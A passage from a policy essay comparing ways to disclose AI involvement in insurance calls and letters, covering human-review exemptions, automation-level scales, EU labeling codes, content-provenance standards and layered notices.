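| UK Article 22A | The system's logic, limitations and risks | The data behind every decision | The decision, before it applies | In force, with guidance in draft |
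| California privacy rules | How to interpret and use the output | The output and other relevant information | The decision | In force, with compliance due by January 2027 |

The claims handler in version E might click "approve" on the model's refusal without opening the file. The handler might instead read the file, compare it with the model's reasons and be free to pay the claim. Or the handler might read everything but be allowed only to confirm that the paperwork is complete, not to overrule the model.

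The next table shows whether each handler's review would count, assuming the rule applies to the refusal and the handler has the right qualifications. For the rules on messages, this means treating the refusal as a text the handler reviews.

| Rule | Clicks without reading | Reads the file and can overrule | Reads the file but may not overrule |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB 3030 | No | Yes | Yes |
| EU Article 50(4) | No | Yes | Perhaps |
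| GDPR Article 22 | Probably not | Probably | Probably not |
| UK Article 22A | No | Yes | No |
| California privacy rules | No | Yes | No |

Approving a message without reading it doesn't clearly satisfy any of the rules. The rules differ mainly on a handler who reads the message but isn't allowed to overrule it. That handler meets the wording of AB 3030, because a person can read and review a message without having any power over it. Under Article 50(4), the company could argue that an expert examined the substance, which is how the Commission defines human review. It couldn't claim editorial control, because that requires authority to approve, alter or reject the text.

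For decisions, the reviewer must have the authority to overrule the model. A handler who notices that the model has misread the policy but has to approve the refusal anyway doesn't help the customer. The handler also hasn't meaningfully agreed to the refusal, because they had no power to reject it.

People can also have the authority to overrule a model but risk punishment for using it. The insurer might let handlers overrule the model but demand a written justification each time, then count these justifications against them at their annual review. California lawmakers tried to address this problem in healthcare with another bill, AB 2575. The Medical Board of California explains that the bill would have banned employers from retaliating against workers who provide direct patient care solely because they overrode a clinical AI system or relied on it. GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026) reports that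 the governor vetoed it. A British or Californian court could still decide that a handler who faces punishment for disagreeing has no real authority, but neither test explicitly covers this.

A handler who passes every test has still approved only the refusal. The AI system composes the explanation for the refusal later, during the call, and the handler may never hear it. If the system gives the customer the wrong reason or appeal deadline, the handler can't have adopted that mistake. An exemption for the decision therefore shouldn't remove the AI label from the call.

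### Whether the exemption rewards token review

Critics object that an exemption encourages companies to do the cheapest review that qualifies. An insurer that saves money by using a model to assess claims would lose much of that saving if a person carefully reassessed each one, but would keep it if the person just clicked to confirm the model's decision. A customer whose claim was refused couldn't tell which had happened. After a quick click, they would be worse off than with no exemption, because the refusal would carry no AI label even though nobody had really checked it.

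The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports something similar in recruitment. Most of the employers the ICO engaged with believed that their automated tools only supported decisions, because managers looked at candidates' scores and chose by hand who went through. But the ICO frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates. In one case study, a manager was trained to review every score but only glanced at candidates marked red before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated, even though the manager clicked the button each time.

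So within one process, a person decided on all the successful candidates but not on some of the rejected ones. The insurer could easily end up with the same pattern. A wrong payment always costs it money, but a wrong refusal may cost it nothing unless the customer complains. Managers who want to control costs would have handlers check the model's proposed payments carefully and move quickly through the refusals, even though the refusals most need checking.

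Supporters reply that this is an argument against weak definitions of review. The newer tests depend on what reviewers know and have the power to do, so having somebody present isn't enough. A regulator can check much of this before examining any cases, by asking for training records and finding out whether handlers can see the full file and whether their software has a button for paying a claim that the model has marked for refusal. An insurer that gave handlers no such button would fail the British and Californian tests.

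This reply is convincing about the handler who may not overrule, but less so about the handler who could overrule and doesn't bother to read. Both tests require the reviewer to examine each case, which is much harder to establish than training or authority. According to JD Supra's *EU AI Act*, under the first draft of the EU's code of practice on AI-generated content, companies that rely on the editorial exemption were to log the reviewer's identity and the date of approval. A name and a date show that somebody approved the text, but not that they read it.

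The time spent on each review would be more informative. A handler who approves 240 refusals in an eight-hour day has an average of two minutes for each, which may be enough for a missed payment deadline but not for a disputed medical history. None of the rules sets a minimum time, and a fixed minimum would probably be too long for simple claims and too short for hard ones. Even a handler who takes enough time may miss errors because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion when other information shows that it is wrong.

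Companies are also more tempted by token review when they have more to lose without the exemption. The UK has made it easier to automate decisions openly. Unless a decision relies on sensitive data such as health records, a company can generally automate it if it informs the customer and lets them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The ICO tells employers either to automate with these safeguards or to involve a person meaningfully in every case.

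An insurer may well save money by openly automating refusals and having a person review only those that customers contest. If it refuses 1,000 claims a month and a proper review takes 15 minutes, reviewing them all takes 250 hours. If 80 customers contest automated refusals, reviewing those takes 20 hours. The insurer then has little reason to pretend that a person decided. But no person ever looks at the other 920 customers' claims, and some of those customers may have had a good case without knowing it. Insurers have more reason to pretend in the EU, where a company must show that a contract, a law or the customer's consent permits the automation at all.

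## The case for a scale of levels

Under a human review exemption, a review either counts or it doesn't. If two minutes per refusal is enough to qualify, an insurer that gives its claims handlers ten minutes gets no extra credit. Supporters of a graded scale think AI involvement is a matter of degree and that companies should report it that way. The insurer could then earn a lower level by having people do more of the work, and customers could tell light AI assistance from full automation.

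Companies could still argue about each boundary on a scale, as Volokh and colleagues warned, but each boundary would matter less. A company that successfully argues that a yes/no label doesn't apply removes the disclosure completely. On a six-level scale, the same company might move from level 4 to level 3, and the customer would still learn that AI did a fair amount of the work.

### Levels of automation

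Engineers debated a similar question long before language models. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) explains that researchers had traditionally given each task either to the person or to the machine. They later proposed intermediate levels to keep operators involved, so operators would know what was going on when they had to step in.

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, set out the best-known scale, in a review of how people remotely control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. It has ten levels, which describe how a person and a computer share a decision. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, restated the list, and also proposed rating four stages of a task separately. In paraphrase, the levels are:

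| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help, so the person decides and acts alone |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
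| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person |

Levels 4, 5, 6 and 8 matter most for mixed cases. Suppose a model assesses the insurer's claims. At level 4 it suggests refusing a claim, and the handler writes and sends the refusal letter. At level 5 the software sends the letter once the handler clicks "approve". At level 6 the letter goes out at five o'clock unless the handler stops it. At level 8 the letter goes out without giving the handler a chance to stop it, and the handler finds out only by looking up the file.

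Levels 5 and 6 differ in what happens when the person does nothing. If the model proposes 200 refusals in a day and the handler has time to read 50, the other 150 customers wait for a decision at level 5, but receive refusals that nobody has read at level 6. The insurer could truthfully describe both as "AI-assisted, with human oversight", so a customer would learn more from the level number.

SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines six levels of driving automation in its standard J3016. The levels differ mainly in what the driver still has to do.

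| SAE level | What the car does | Who must watch the road |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or brief emergency help at most | The driver |
| 1 | Controls either steering or speed | The driver |
| 2 | Controls both steering and speed | The driver |
| 3 | Drives itself in certain conditions | The car, but the driver must take over on request |
| 4 | Drives itself in certain conditions, and can stop safely without help | The car, within those conditions |
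| 5 | Drives itself wherever a person could drive | The car |

The boundary between levels 2 and 3 matters most to the person in the driver's seat, because at level 3 they are allowed to stop watching. A supervisor of twelve AI calls is closer to level 3, because nobody can follow twelve conversations at once. The supervisor waits for an alert, much as a level 3 driver waits for a request to take over.

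*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for sorting companies' AI agents by risk, cites the driving levels to show that a scale can serve as a basis for regulation and industry practice. The driving levels are good evidence that people can agree on a scale and use it. But they define what drivers have to do, and a customer on the phone has no equivalent duty. A level is useful to the customer only if it helps them decide something, such as whether to double-check an appeal deadline or ask for a person.

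### Scales made for AI

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the role of the user, meaning whoever asks the agent to do something. It illustrates each level with the same model, the same tools and the same request, for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI.

- Level 1, operator: the user plans and directs the work, and the agent helps when asked or suggests things like search terms.
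- Level 2, collaborator: the user and the agent share the planning and the work, and the user can take over at any time.
- Level 3, consultant: the agent leads and asks the user for advice, but the user may have no way to take control directly.
- Level 4, approver: the agent contacts the user only when it gets stuck, needs something like a password, or wants approval for a consequential action.
- Level 5, observer: the user can read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch, but can't otherwise intervene.

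Here, "operator" means a user who stays in charge, not just any employee who works with or supervises an AI system.

Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, since the agent has the same abilities at every level. The insurer could use the same voice agent at level 2 for disputed claims and at level 5 for changes of address. If the insurer reported the level, customers would know how it had chosen to use the agent, which they couldn't work out from how fluent the agent sounded.

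Feng and colleagues also suggest that an outside body could certify the highest level at which an agent may operate. The developer would submit the agent with evidence of how it behaves, and would need to renew the certificate after changing the agent's tools or setting. Testers would first run the agent on a set of tasks without help, then add human involvement in stages until it succeeded often enough. But this test measures how much help an agent needs, not how much supervision it gets. An agent that could explain refusals unaided would be rated level 5 even if an employee listened to every call.

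Those levels are aimed at developers and auditors. In *The Reported Engagement with AI Level (REAL) Rating* (2026), Goumiri, Cortez-Rodriguez and colleagues at the non-profit Real Good AI propose a six-level label for the public.

| REAL level | When it applies |
|---|---|
| 0: No AI | A person made everything without AI tools |
| 1: Automation | AI only did basic refinement, such as correcting spelling or cleaning up audio |
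| 2: Brainstorming | AI helped with ideas, structure or research, but a person produced the final work |
| 3: Moderate AI | The work contains AI-generated parts, but they aren't its focus and don't change its core meaning |
| 4: Major AI | AI contributed as much as a human co-author, or substantially changed the meaning |
| 5: Full AI | AI generated everything from prompts, somebody copied a whole document from a language model, or users interact directly with an AI model |

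To find the level, the creator answers yes/no questions in a decision tree. Text, audio and visuals have separate trees, and the highest result becomes the rating for the whole work. For example, a video game with human-written code and human-made 3D models gets level 4 if its AI-generated background music is rated level 4. The label would appear in a place such as a document's title page or an email's footer.

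Goumiri and colleagues say that the risk of errors, bias and loss of human agency rises with the level. They liken their scale to SAE's, though it grades how much AI contributed and doesn't assign anyone the job of watching for mistakes. The rating is voluntary and relies on creators to report honestly. They rate their own paper 2 because they used AI for brainstorming and summarising research.

Several other scales use the same numbers differently. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares the user-role scale with an earlier one based on the AI's role. In the earlier scale, the AI is a "consultant" at level 2 and contributes only when a person calls on it. In the newer one, the user is the consultant at level 3 and the agent leads. The University of Colorado Boulder's *AI Assessment Scale*, which teachers can use to tell students how much AI they may use, starts at level 1, which means no AI,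 whereas level 1 of REAL includes grammar checkers. If different companies adopted different scales, "level 4" would mean little to a customer.

### The EU's attempt at a middle category

The European Union considered a much shorter scale for its voluntary code of practice on labeling AI content. The scale was for the part of the code that covers deepfakes and published text on matters of public interest, so it wouldn't apply to the insurer's call.

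The European Commission's *Prima bozza del Codice di condotta sulla trasparenza* (2025), the first draft of the code, divided labeled content into two categories. "Fully AI-generated" content was generated autonomously by an AI system, without authentic material by a human author. "AI-assisted" content had "mixed human and AI involvement". To count as AI-assisted, images, audio and video needed AI involvement that affected qualities such as meaning, factual accuracy or emotional tone, while text needed AI involvement that substantially affected the content. Together with unlabeled content, these categories made a scale of three levels.

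The middle category, "AI-assisted", was very broad. The draft's examples included swapping a face or voice, having AI rewrite or summarise a person's text, and removing background noise so that an interview seemed to take place somewhere else. A reader who saw the label couldn't tell whether AI had cleaned up a recording or replaced the speaker's face or voice.

The European Commission's *Commission publishes second draft of Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling* (2026) announced that the drafters had "completely removed" the split, as part of a revision meant to simplify the commitments, give companies more flexibility and reduce the cost of complying. The European Commission's *Second Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) adds in its introduction that the drafters made measures voluntary if these went beyond the AI Act. This probably explains why the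 split was removed, since Article 50(4) only requires companies to disclose that AI generated or manipulated the content, not which of the two it did.

The drafters cited research suggesting that an interactive label, with a second layer explaining what AI had changed, could improve trustworthiness. But not every company would have the technology, and the deadline was close, so they proposed a simple label first and a detailed layer later.

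The final version of the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) uses only the letters "AI" as its main label. The code encourages companies to add whether AI generated or modified the content, and what it modified. The spoken disclaimer for audio deepfakes must, "where appropriate", include whether the audio is generated or manipulated. A task force will look for common ways to disclose the type of AI involvement.

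The split therefore remains an option. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) describes three free icons. One marks content that AI generated entirely, another marks content that AI modified, and the third is a plain version to which companies can add detail. According to the law firm Philip Lee, the first is for content with no human-created elements or human editorial control apart from prompting. The second is for content that a person made and AI then partly changed. An article that a model drafted and an editor partly rewrote fits neither description well, because it has human-created elements but no human original for the AI to modify.

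AI Central's *What Counts as AI-Generated?* criticised the second draft for leaving open when content becomes AI-generated enough to need a label. The drafters had left questions of scope to the Commission's guidelines, which can settle whether an article needs a label. But readers who see only the letters "AI" on a label still won't know whether a model wrote the article or rewrote one paragraph.

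### Rating the insurer's calls

The table rates the five versions of the insurer's call on the three scales. The ratings are approximate because none of the scales is specifically for phone calls. The ratings for the user's role treat the employee as the user, or the insurer if no employee takes part.

| Version | Sheridan and Verplank (1–10) | User's role (1–5) | REAL (0–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: employee talks, AI takes notes | 1 for the conversation | 1 | 0 or 1 |
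| B: employee reads out AI's sentences | 4 | 1 | 5, or less if the employee adds a lot |
| C: employee's words, synthetic or altered voice | 1 for the words, 7 or higher for an altered voice | 1 for the words | 4 or 5 if synthetic, anywhere from 1 to 4 for accents |
| D: AI talks, employee watches twelve calls | 7 to 9 | Features of 2, 3 and 4 | 5 |
| E: AI talks alone, person approved the refusal | 8 or higher for the call, 5 for the refusal | 5 for the call, 4 for the refusal | 5 |

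Sheridan and Verplank's scale separates version B from versions D and E quite well. In B, the software suggests a sentence and nothing happens until the employee says it, so the call is at level 4. In D, the AI speaks without waiting for approval, and the supervisor has no chance to veto a sentence before the customer hears it, which rules out level 6. If the supervisor follows a live transcript of every call, the calls are at level 7. If the supervisor can open any call but usually doesn't, they are at level 8. If the supervisor relies on alerts, the software decides when to inform them, which is level 9.

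So the scale gives a high rating to an arrangement that a vendor might advertise as human oversight. It also distinguishes a supervisor who follows four calls from one who waits for alerts on a hundred, which none of the yes/no rules does. But the insurer would have to report what its supervisors do rather than what the software allows them to do.

Version D is harder to classify by user-role level. A supervisor who can take over at any moment has a collaborator's control, and one who privately guides the AI acts as a consultant. If the same supervisor does nothing until an alert sounds, their role is closer to an approver's. A company would be tempted to report level 2 because supervisors have a button for taking over, even if they hardly ever press it.

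REAL gives version B the same rating as version E. If the model wrote every sentence, the text is at level 5, because somebody copied all of it from a language model and the level applies "regardless of subsequent human editing". The audio is at level 0 because the customer hears a human voice, but the highest level determines the overall rating. Version E also reaches level 5 in a second way, because the customer interacts directly with an AI model.

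The yes/no rules let the insurer present version B as a human call, while REAL would have it report full AI. REAL's approach makes sense if disclosure is meant to help customers judge how far to rely on an answer, because the model can be wrong about the appeal deadline whoever reads it out. But the rating doesn't tell the customer whether a person is on the line, and it doesn't change if an employee notices a wrong deadline and corrects it. An insurer that expected level 5 with or without the employee could save money by removing the employee.

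The rating for version C is also hard to reconcile with the idea that risk rises with the level. A call could be rated level 4 or 5 because a synthetic voice reads it out, even though an employee chose every word. Accent software might count as audio clean-up (level 1) or as a substantial AI contribution (level 4), and the insurer would presumably choose level 1.

For written messages, the rating depends on who wrote the first draft. If a model drafts a letter and an employee rewrites nine-tenths of it, the letter is still level 5 on a literal reading of REAL. If the employee writes the first draft and a model rewrites nine-tenths, the letter is probably level 4, even though the model wrote much more of the final text. Level 5 would also cover most messages that Allstate's claims staff send, while a human review exemption could remove the label from those messages.

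### Whether one number is enough

The ratings for versions C and E are awkward because a single number has to cover separate things, like the words and the voice, or the call and the refusal. The US Defense Department had the same problem with drones and other unmanned vehicles. *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a report by an advisory task force of the Defense Science Board, reviewed many department-funded studies on levels of autonomy. It found them "not particularly helpful" for designing these vehicles and recommended that the department abandon the levels.

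The Defense Science Board task force argued that levels draw attention to the computer and away from how well it works with its operator. It also observed that a system performs several functions, some with a person closely involved and others without, so it can be at more than one level at the same time. The division of work may also change between phases of a mission. The task force preferred to state which functions the person and the computer each perform, and when.

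Part of this criticism is specific to engineering. The task force worried that developers who aimed for a higher level would build systems that failed in unexpected conditions and needed extra staff. A label on a phone call doesn't have that effect, at least not directly. But the objection that a system can be at several levels at once applies fully to the insurer. In version E, the refusal is at level 5 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale and the call is at level 8 or higher. If the insurer reports only the higher level, the customer won't learn that a person approved the refusal. If it reports only the lower one, the call sounds more human than it is.

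Averaging doesn't help, because the numbers give only an order. Suppose half of a call is at level 4, with an employee reading out suggestions, and the other half is at level 8, with the AI talking alone. The average is 6, the level at which a person has a limited time to veto each action, but nobody had that chance at any point in the call. Averaging REAL's text and audio results can also hide who did what. Version B would score 5 for text and 0 for audio, and a synthetic version C might score 0 for text and 5 for audio. Both average 2.5, even though the employee and the AI have swapped roles.

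Levels may also change during a call. If the AI talks for eight minutes and the supervisor for two, the insurer has to predict that split to label the call at the start. A car can also move between driving levels during a journey, but the dashboard can show the driver which system is on. The insurer could announce each change aloud, as it could with a yes/no label, but a number would be harder to follow than "you are now speaking to a person".

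Levels don't necessarily settle who is responsible, either. A paper by David Kaber of North Carolina State University lists this among the criticisms of such scales, according to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*. At level 5 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, a person approves each action, which seems to make the handler responsible for a wrong refusal, even though a handler with two minutes per file may have had little chance to find the mistake. Feng and colleagues have a similar concern about their own level 4, where users who lose interest may approve actions without thinking.

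Supporters of a scale can reply that some of these problems come from misusing it. The Defense Science Board itself pointed out that Sheridan had offered the levels as a vocabulary for describing how a person and a machine are interacting at a given time. Others then treated a level as a fixed property of a whole vehicle. Used as Sheridan intended, the scale can give one level for the refusal and another for the call. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) similarly lets the same person or AI system have different levels depending on the task and context. This makes the ratings more accurate, but the customer then hears several numbers and has to know what each one describes.

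Their other reply is that a rough order is still better than a yes/no label. This is convincing for written messages. Even an imprecise scale can distinguish a letter that an employee wrote and AI corrected for grammar, which REAL puts at level 1, from one that a model wrote from scratch, which gets level 5. A yes/no label has to treat both letters the same or draw a line somewhere between them, and a customer who sees "AI" on a letter can't tell whether AI wrote it or only corrected the grammar.

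The reply is weaker for phone calls, at least on the REAL scale. Versions B, D and E are all at level 5, and a synthetic version C is at level 4 or 5, so most calls that involve much AI would get nearly the same label. Customers would learn more from the scale than from a yes/no label that leaves out version B, but not much more than from one that includes it.

A scale for calls might work better if it graded only one thing, such as how much control a person has over the words. SAE's levels, similarly, mostly grade how much of the driving is left to the driver. The lowest level would cover calls where a person composes the words, as in versions A and C. The second would cover calls where a person can change the AI's words before the customer hears them, as in B. The third would cover calls where a person can only correct the words afterwards, as in D, and the fourth would cover calls where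 nobody can, as in E. These levels would give the customer a fair idea of how likely somebody was to catch a wrong deadline. But they would leave out the synthetic voice in version C and the model's part in the refusal in version E, so the insurer would have to disclose those separately.

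## The case for describing who did which task

Supporters of task description would drop the levels. The insurer would disclose separately who or what wrote the words, spoke them and decided to refuse. The Defense Science Board task force preferred a similar approach for drones.

Supporters of describing who did which task argue mainly that each purpose of disclosure requires a different fact. A customer who wants to talk to a person needs to know who is on the line, one who is about to rely on an appeal deadline needs to know where that date came from, and one who wants to challenge a refusal needs to know who made that decision.

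### Four stages instead of one scale

When Parasuraman and colleagues restated the ten levels of automation, they noted that the levels mostly describe how a decision is made and carried out, but a system must first collect and interpret information. They therefore divided a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting. Engineers can automate each stage to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic, so each system has four ratings.

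The model was meant to help engineers decide which functions to automate and how far, but it also helps explain what went wrong with an insurance claim. Suppose software collects the photos and repair bills, an AI model compares them with the policy, a claims handler decides, and software sends the letter. Every stage except the decision is highly automated. Another insurer might have an employee collect and summarise the evidence, then let an AI model decide. A customer of the first insurer should ask whether the software missed a photo, while a customer of the second should ask for a person to reconsider the claim.

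The stages also apply to each sentence of a call. In version B, software transcribes what the customer says, works out what they are asking and picks an answer, which the employee says aloud. If version C uses a synthetic voice, the employee does everything except the speaking.

### A description with four entries

A customer doesn't need a rating for every stage of every sentence. A description of a call can combine the stages before speaking into one entry for who chose the words, and use another for whose voice the customer hears. The refusal happened before the call and had its own stages, so it needs an entry for who made the decision. The last entry, for who can step in, covers whether a person can change what the system does. It doesn't correspond to any stage, but it matters to a customer whose problem the system can't handle.

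| Version | Who chose the words | Whose voice the customer hears | Who made the decision | Who can step in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The employee | The employee's | A claims handler | The employee, who is already talking |
| B | An AI system, unless the employee changes them | The employee's | A claims handler | The employee, before the customer hears each sentence |
| C | The employee | A synthetic voice, or the employee's with a different accent | A claims handler | The employee, but only over the words |
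| D | An AI system | A synthetic voice | A claims handler | A supervisor of twelve calls, usually after the customer has heard the sentence |
| E | An AI system | A synthetic voice | A model proposed it and a claims handler approved it | Nobody during the call |

No two versions have the same profile. For a written message, the last entry would be who checked the text before it went out.

The insurer could turn each profile into two spoken sentences. The times below assume a speed of 2.4 words per second.

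| Version | What the customer would hear | Length |
|---|---|---|
| A | "I'm an employee, and I'll explain this in my own words. A claims handler made the decision." | 17 words, 7 seconds |
| B | "I'm a person, but an AI system suggests much of what I say, and I can change it. A claims handler made the decision." | 24 words, 10 seconds |
| C | "I'm a person choosing my own words, but software produces the voice you hear. A claims handler made the decision." | 20 words, 8 seconds |
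| D | "This is an AI system, and an employee supervising twelve calls can take over if you ask. A claims handler made the decision." | 23 words, 10 seconds |
| E | "This is an AI system, and no employee is following this call. An AI model proposed refusing your claim, and a claims handler approved the refusal." | 26 words, 11 seconds |

With accent software, the employee in version C would say "software changes my accent" instead.

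The sentence for version B goes further than EU law requires. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the duty to disclose doesn't apply to an AI system that communicates "through a human intermediary". A task description mentions both the employee and the AI system, so its writer doesn't have to decide whether the employee's presence makes the call human.

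The sentence for version E is weak because "approved the refusal" is also true of a handler who clicked to approve it without opening the file. Describing who did which task therefore still requires a definition of meaningful human involvement. If the handler's review met that definition, the insurer could say that a handler approved the refusal. Otherwise, it would have to say that an AI model refused the claim.

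The four entries also leave out the AI's notes. In version A, a mistake in those notes could cost the customer money if somebody reads them when deciding the appeal. The insurer could add an entry for notes, and another for the warm tone that a company like Allstate sets its writing tool to produce. Each would help some customers, but the list would soon be too long for a phone call, so somebody has to choose the entries, just as somebody has to draw the boundaries on a scale.

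### Sorting calls by the risk of confusion

Regulators could also use the division of tasks to decide which calls need a notice at all. Four US consumer and privacy groups proposed this in November 2024, in response to the FCC's plan to require a notice on all calls with an AI-generated voice. In *Reply Comments*, written on the groups' behalf, Saunders and Carter (2024) argued that many of these calls didn't need one. They wanted the requirement to depend on whether a call was likely to mislead people about who was responsible for it or confuse them about whether they were speaking to a human.

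They sorted calls into three types. Simple informational calls, such as medical appointment reminders or website login codes, would need no extra notice, because a person has directed the words and it makes no difference to the recipient whether the voice is a recording of a human or comes from AI. In interactive calls, generative AI asks the recipient questions and answers theirs. The third type uses an AI-generated voice to impersonate a specific person, or falsely claims to come from a particular business or government body.

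Interactive calls and impersonations would need a notice at the start. The recipient would also need to have agreed specifically to AI calls, not just to calls with a recorded or artificial voice. An exception would apply if the recipient had consented to a call from the person whose voice the AI imitates.

Saunders and Carter gave the example of a debt collector's AI system that asks what somebody can afford and then presses for payment. A person who mistakes the system for a human may not suspect that it could invent a fact, or that biased data could make it harsher with some people than with others. An appointment reminder carries much less of this risk because it can't respond to what the recipient says.

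This proposal would treat the insurer's calls differently than the FCC's proposal would. Versions D and E are interactive, so they would need the notice. Version B has no artificial voice, so neither proposal would require a notice at the start. If version C used a synthetic voice, the FCC would require a notice. The consumer groups probably wouldn't, because the customer is talking to a real person who directs the words. They would require one if the synthetic voice imitated somebody else, such as the customer's usual agent, without the customer's prior consent.

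Simple calls are harder to define now that a model can write a different message for every customer. The insurer might have a model write an explanation of each customer's refusal, then send it as a recording without anyone reading it. Informational calls are exempt because a person directed the words, and nobody directed these. A rule about interactive calls might still miss the recording, because the customer can't interact with it. A rule based on who chose the words would cover the recording.

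The groups' proposal still results in a yes/no notice, and they did not specify its wording. Lawmakers could combine the approaches by using the risk of confusion to decide which calls need a disclosure, and the four entries to decide what to include in it.

### Source types in media files

Publishers and software companies can already record mixed origins in images, audio, video and documents. IPTC's *Digital Source Type*, a vocabulary from a news media standards body, has separate values for media created with generative AI, media edited with generative AI, and media that people edited with non-generative tools. Other values cover recordings from real life and composites in which at least one element comes from generative AI.

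In September 2024, IPTC retired the value "minor human edits" from its vocabulary and told users to choose "human edits" instead. Users can now record what kind of work a person did without deciding whether it was minor.

A single value still can't describe a file that several people or tools worked on in turn. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identify synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026) explains how to attach a value to each action. C2PA is a coalition that maintains a technical standard for Content Credentials, which are digitally signed records of where a file came from. A record can show that an AI system created an image and that a person edited it later, and can list the software used for each step. It can also mark the regions of an image, paragraphs of a document or segments of audio that AI changed.

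C2PA's *A New Implementation Guide for Content Credentials* (2026) adds that a separate part of the record can state the degree of human oversight, offering transparency "well beyond a binary" label. So C2PA allows for degrees of human oversight, but keeps them separate from who made or edited the content.

This would help with letters that a model and an employee both worked on, which REAL rates by who wrote the first draft. A Content Credential could show the drafting and the rewriting as separate actions and mark the paragraphs that AI changed. A reader could then see who started the letter and where AI contributed to the final text.

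Calls are more difficult. If the insurer recorded version B, the natural source type would be a digital capture from real life, the same as for version A. That describes the sound correctly but doesn't show that an AI system wrote the sentences. The standard allows a component of a file to have its own source type, so the insurer could in principle list the AI's script as a component of the recording. But the source types were designed to describe media files, and a customer on a live call has no file to inspect.

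### Notices for each feature

Talkdesk, which sells call-centre software, takes a simpler approach and recommends a disclosure for each of its AI features. For a tool that rewrites an employee's messages, the notice says the text "was generated with the assistance of" an AI system. For an AI agent that serves customers itself, the notice says the customer is interacting with an AI system and may ask for a live agent at any time. Both notices add that AI-generated content may be incomplete or contain errors.

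Call summaries and quality analytics that only employees see are on a separate list. An icon shows employees that these tools use AI, but customers don't get a notice. The notes in version A would probably belong on this list.

This is only one supplier's practice, and Talkdesk warns customers not to treat the wording as legal advice. But it shows that a company can be more specific than just saying "AI" without measuring how much the AI did. An insurer that knows which features are switched on can choose the matching notices.

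The notices still don't fully describe the tasks. "With the assistance of" could mean that AI corrected two words or rewrote nearly everything, and customers can't tell from the notice whether the employee read the result. A customer who hears that AI content may contain errors also doesn't learn whether the warning applies to the decision on their claim. It is easier for the company to list products than tasks, but customers want to know about the tasks.

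### Length and layered notice

The main problem with giving a profile on the phone is that the customer has to take in several facts before hearing what happened to their claim. Unlike someone reading a label or a timeline on a screen, a caller can't look back at a sentence they missed and has to ask for it again. Length is a more obvious objection but a smaller problem. The sentences for the five versions take 7 to 11 seconds to say, compared with about three for "You are speaking to an AI system". All of them are shorter than the FCC's 15-second draft disclosure for foreign call centres, so length alone doesn't rule them out.

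Supporters can reply by proposing layered notice, which gives a short phrase first and details on request. In version D, the AI system might say, "I'm an AI system. You can ask me at any time who decided your claim or who is supervising this call." The insurer could also send all four entries by text message, or print them in the refusal letter, so the customer can read them before appealing.

The EU's code of practice on AI-generated content already takes this approach to deepfakes and some published text, with an optional second layer behind the "AI" icon. The European Commission adds that long or live audio should include reminders at regular intervals where appropriate, and at least after interruptions.

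Reminders would also be useful in version D. When the supervisor took over, the insurer could announce only what had changed instead of repeating all four entries.

Many customers given a layered notice will never ask for the details, so a company could use the second layer for facts it would rather not mention. In version E, "I'm an AI system" would be an accurate first phrase, but the customer might not learn that a model had proposed the refusal.

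Lawmakers could address this by requiring the first phrase to mention any important work AI did that the customer would otherwise assume a person had done. The insurer would then mention the wording in version B, the voice in version C and the proposed refusal in version E. It wouldn't need to say anything first in version A, where the customer's assumptions are correct. This rule would keep most first phrases short, but regulators would have to decide what customers assume, and those assumptions will change as AI calls become more common.

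### The records a description needs

Another objection is that few companies keep the records needed for an accurate profile. An insurer may know that its employees use AI prompts without knowing how often they changed the wording on a particular call. Layered notice doesn't solve this problem and may make it worse, because a customer who asks for details expects the company to have them.

However, much of the profile doesn't depend on records of individual calls. When the insurer sets up version D, it knows that an AI system chooses the words, that the voice is synthetic and that one employee supervises twelve calls. In version B, it knows whether the software and its own policies let employees change the prompts. If they do, the employee can truthfully say "I can change it" at the start of every call. Saying "I changed a third of it" would require a record of that call, and nobody could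 say it until the call was over.

A description of the set-up is therefore easy to write, but it leaves out what people did. The disclosure would be the same whether an employee reads every prompt aloud or ignores half of them, and whether a supervisor never steps in or listens closely and often takes over. The number of calls per supervisor is worth including because it gives the customer some idea of how much attention to expect.

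More detailed records take work to keep, but they may benefit the people who keep them. For *Unspectacular Feed*, LeeYouk (2026) interviewed two people who make online content and four who view it. One creator had used AI to adapt magazine images to a layout and hadn't disclosed it, partly because they worried viewers would assume AI had made the whole post and scroll past. A more specific disclosure could correct that assumption. The other creator regarded prompts as private creative work, so asking for too much detail could also discourage disclosure.

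LeeYouk then built a tool for crediting where, how and why a creator had used AI in an image, and tested it with 15 creators and 15 viewers. Creators said it helped them explain their choices precisely. Viewers used the details to judge the posts, but didn't consistently trust an image even when they approved of its disclosure. The groups were small and the images were of a conflict, so the results may not apply to insurance calls, but they suggest that companies shouldn't expect a detailed disclosure to win customers' trust by itself. That may be good for the insurer's customer, because the appeal deadline can be wrong even when the account of who did what is accurate.

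The description also doesn't settle who is responsible if the customer is told the wrong deadline and misses the real one. In version B, the insurer could point out that the employee was free to correct the sentence, and the employee could point out that an AI system wrote it. Both claims would be consistent with the disclosure. A fifth entry naming the office responsible for everything said on the call might help this customer more than the other four.

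## The case for holding the deployer responsible whatever the label says

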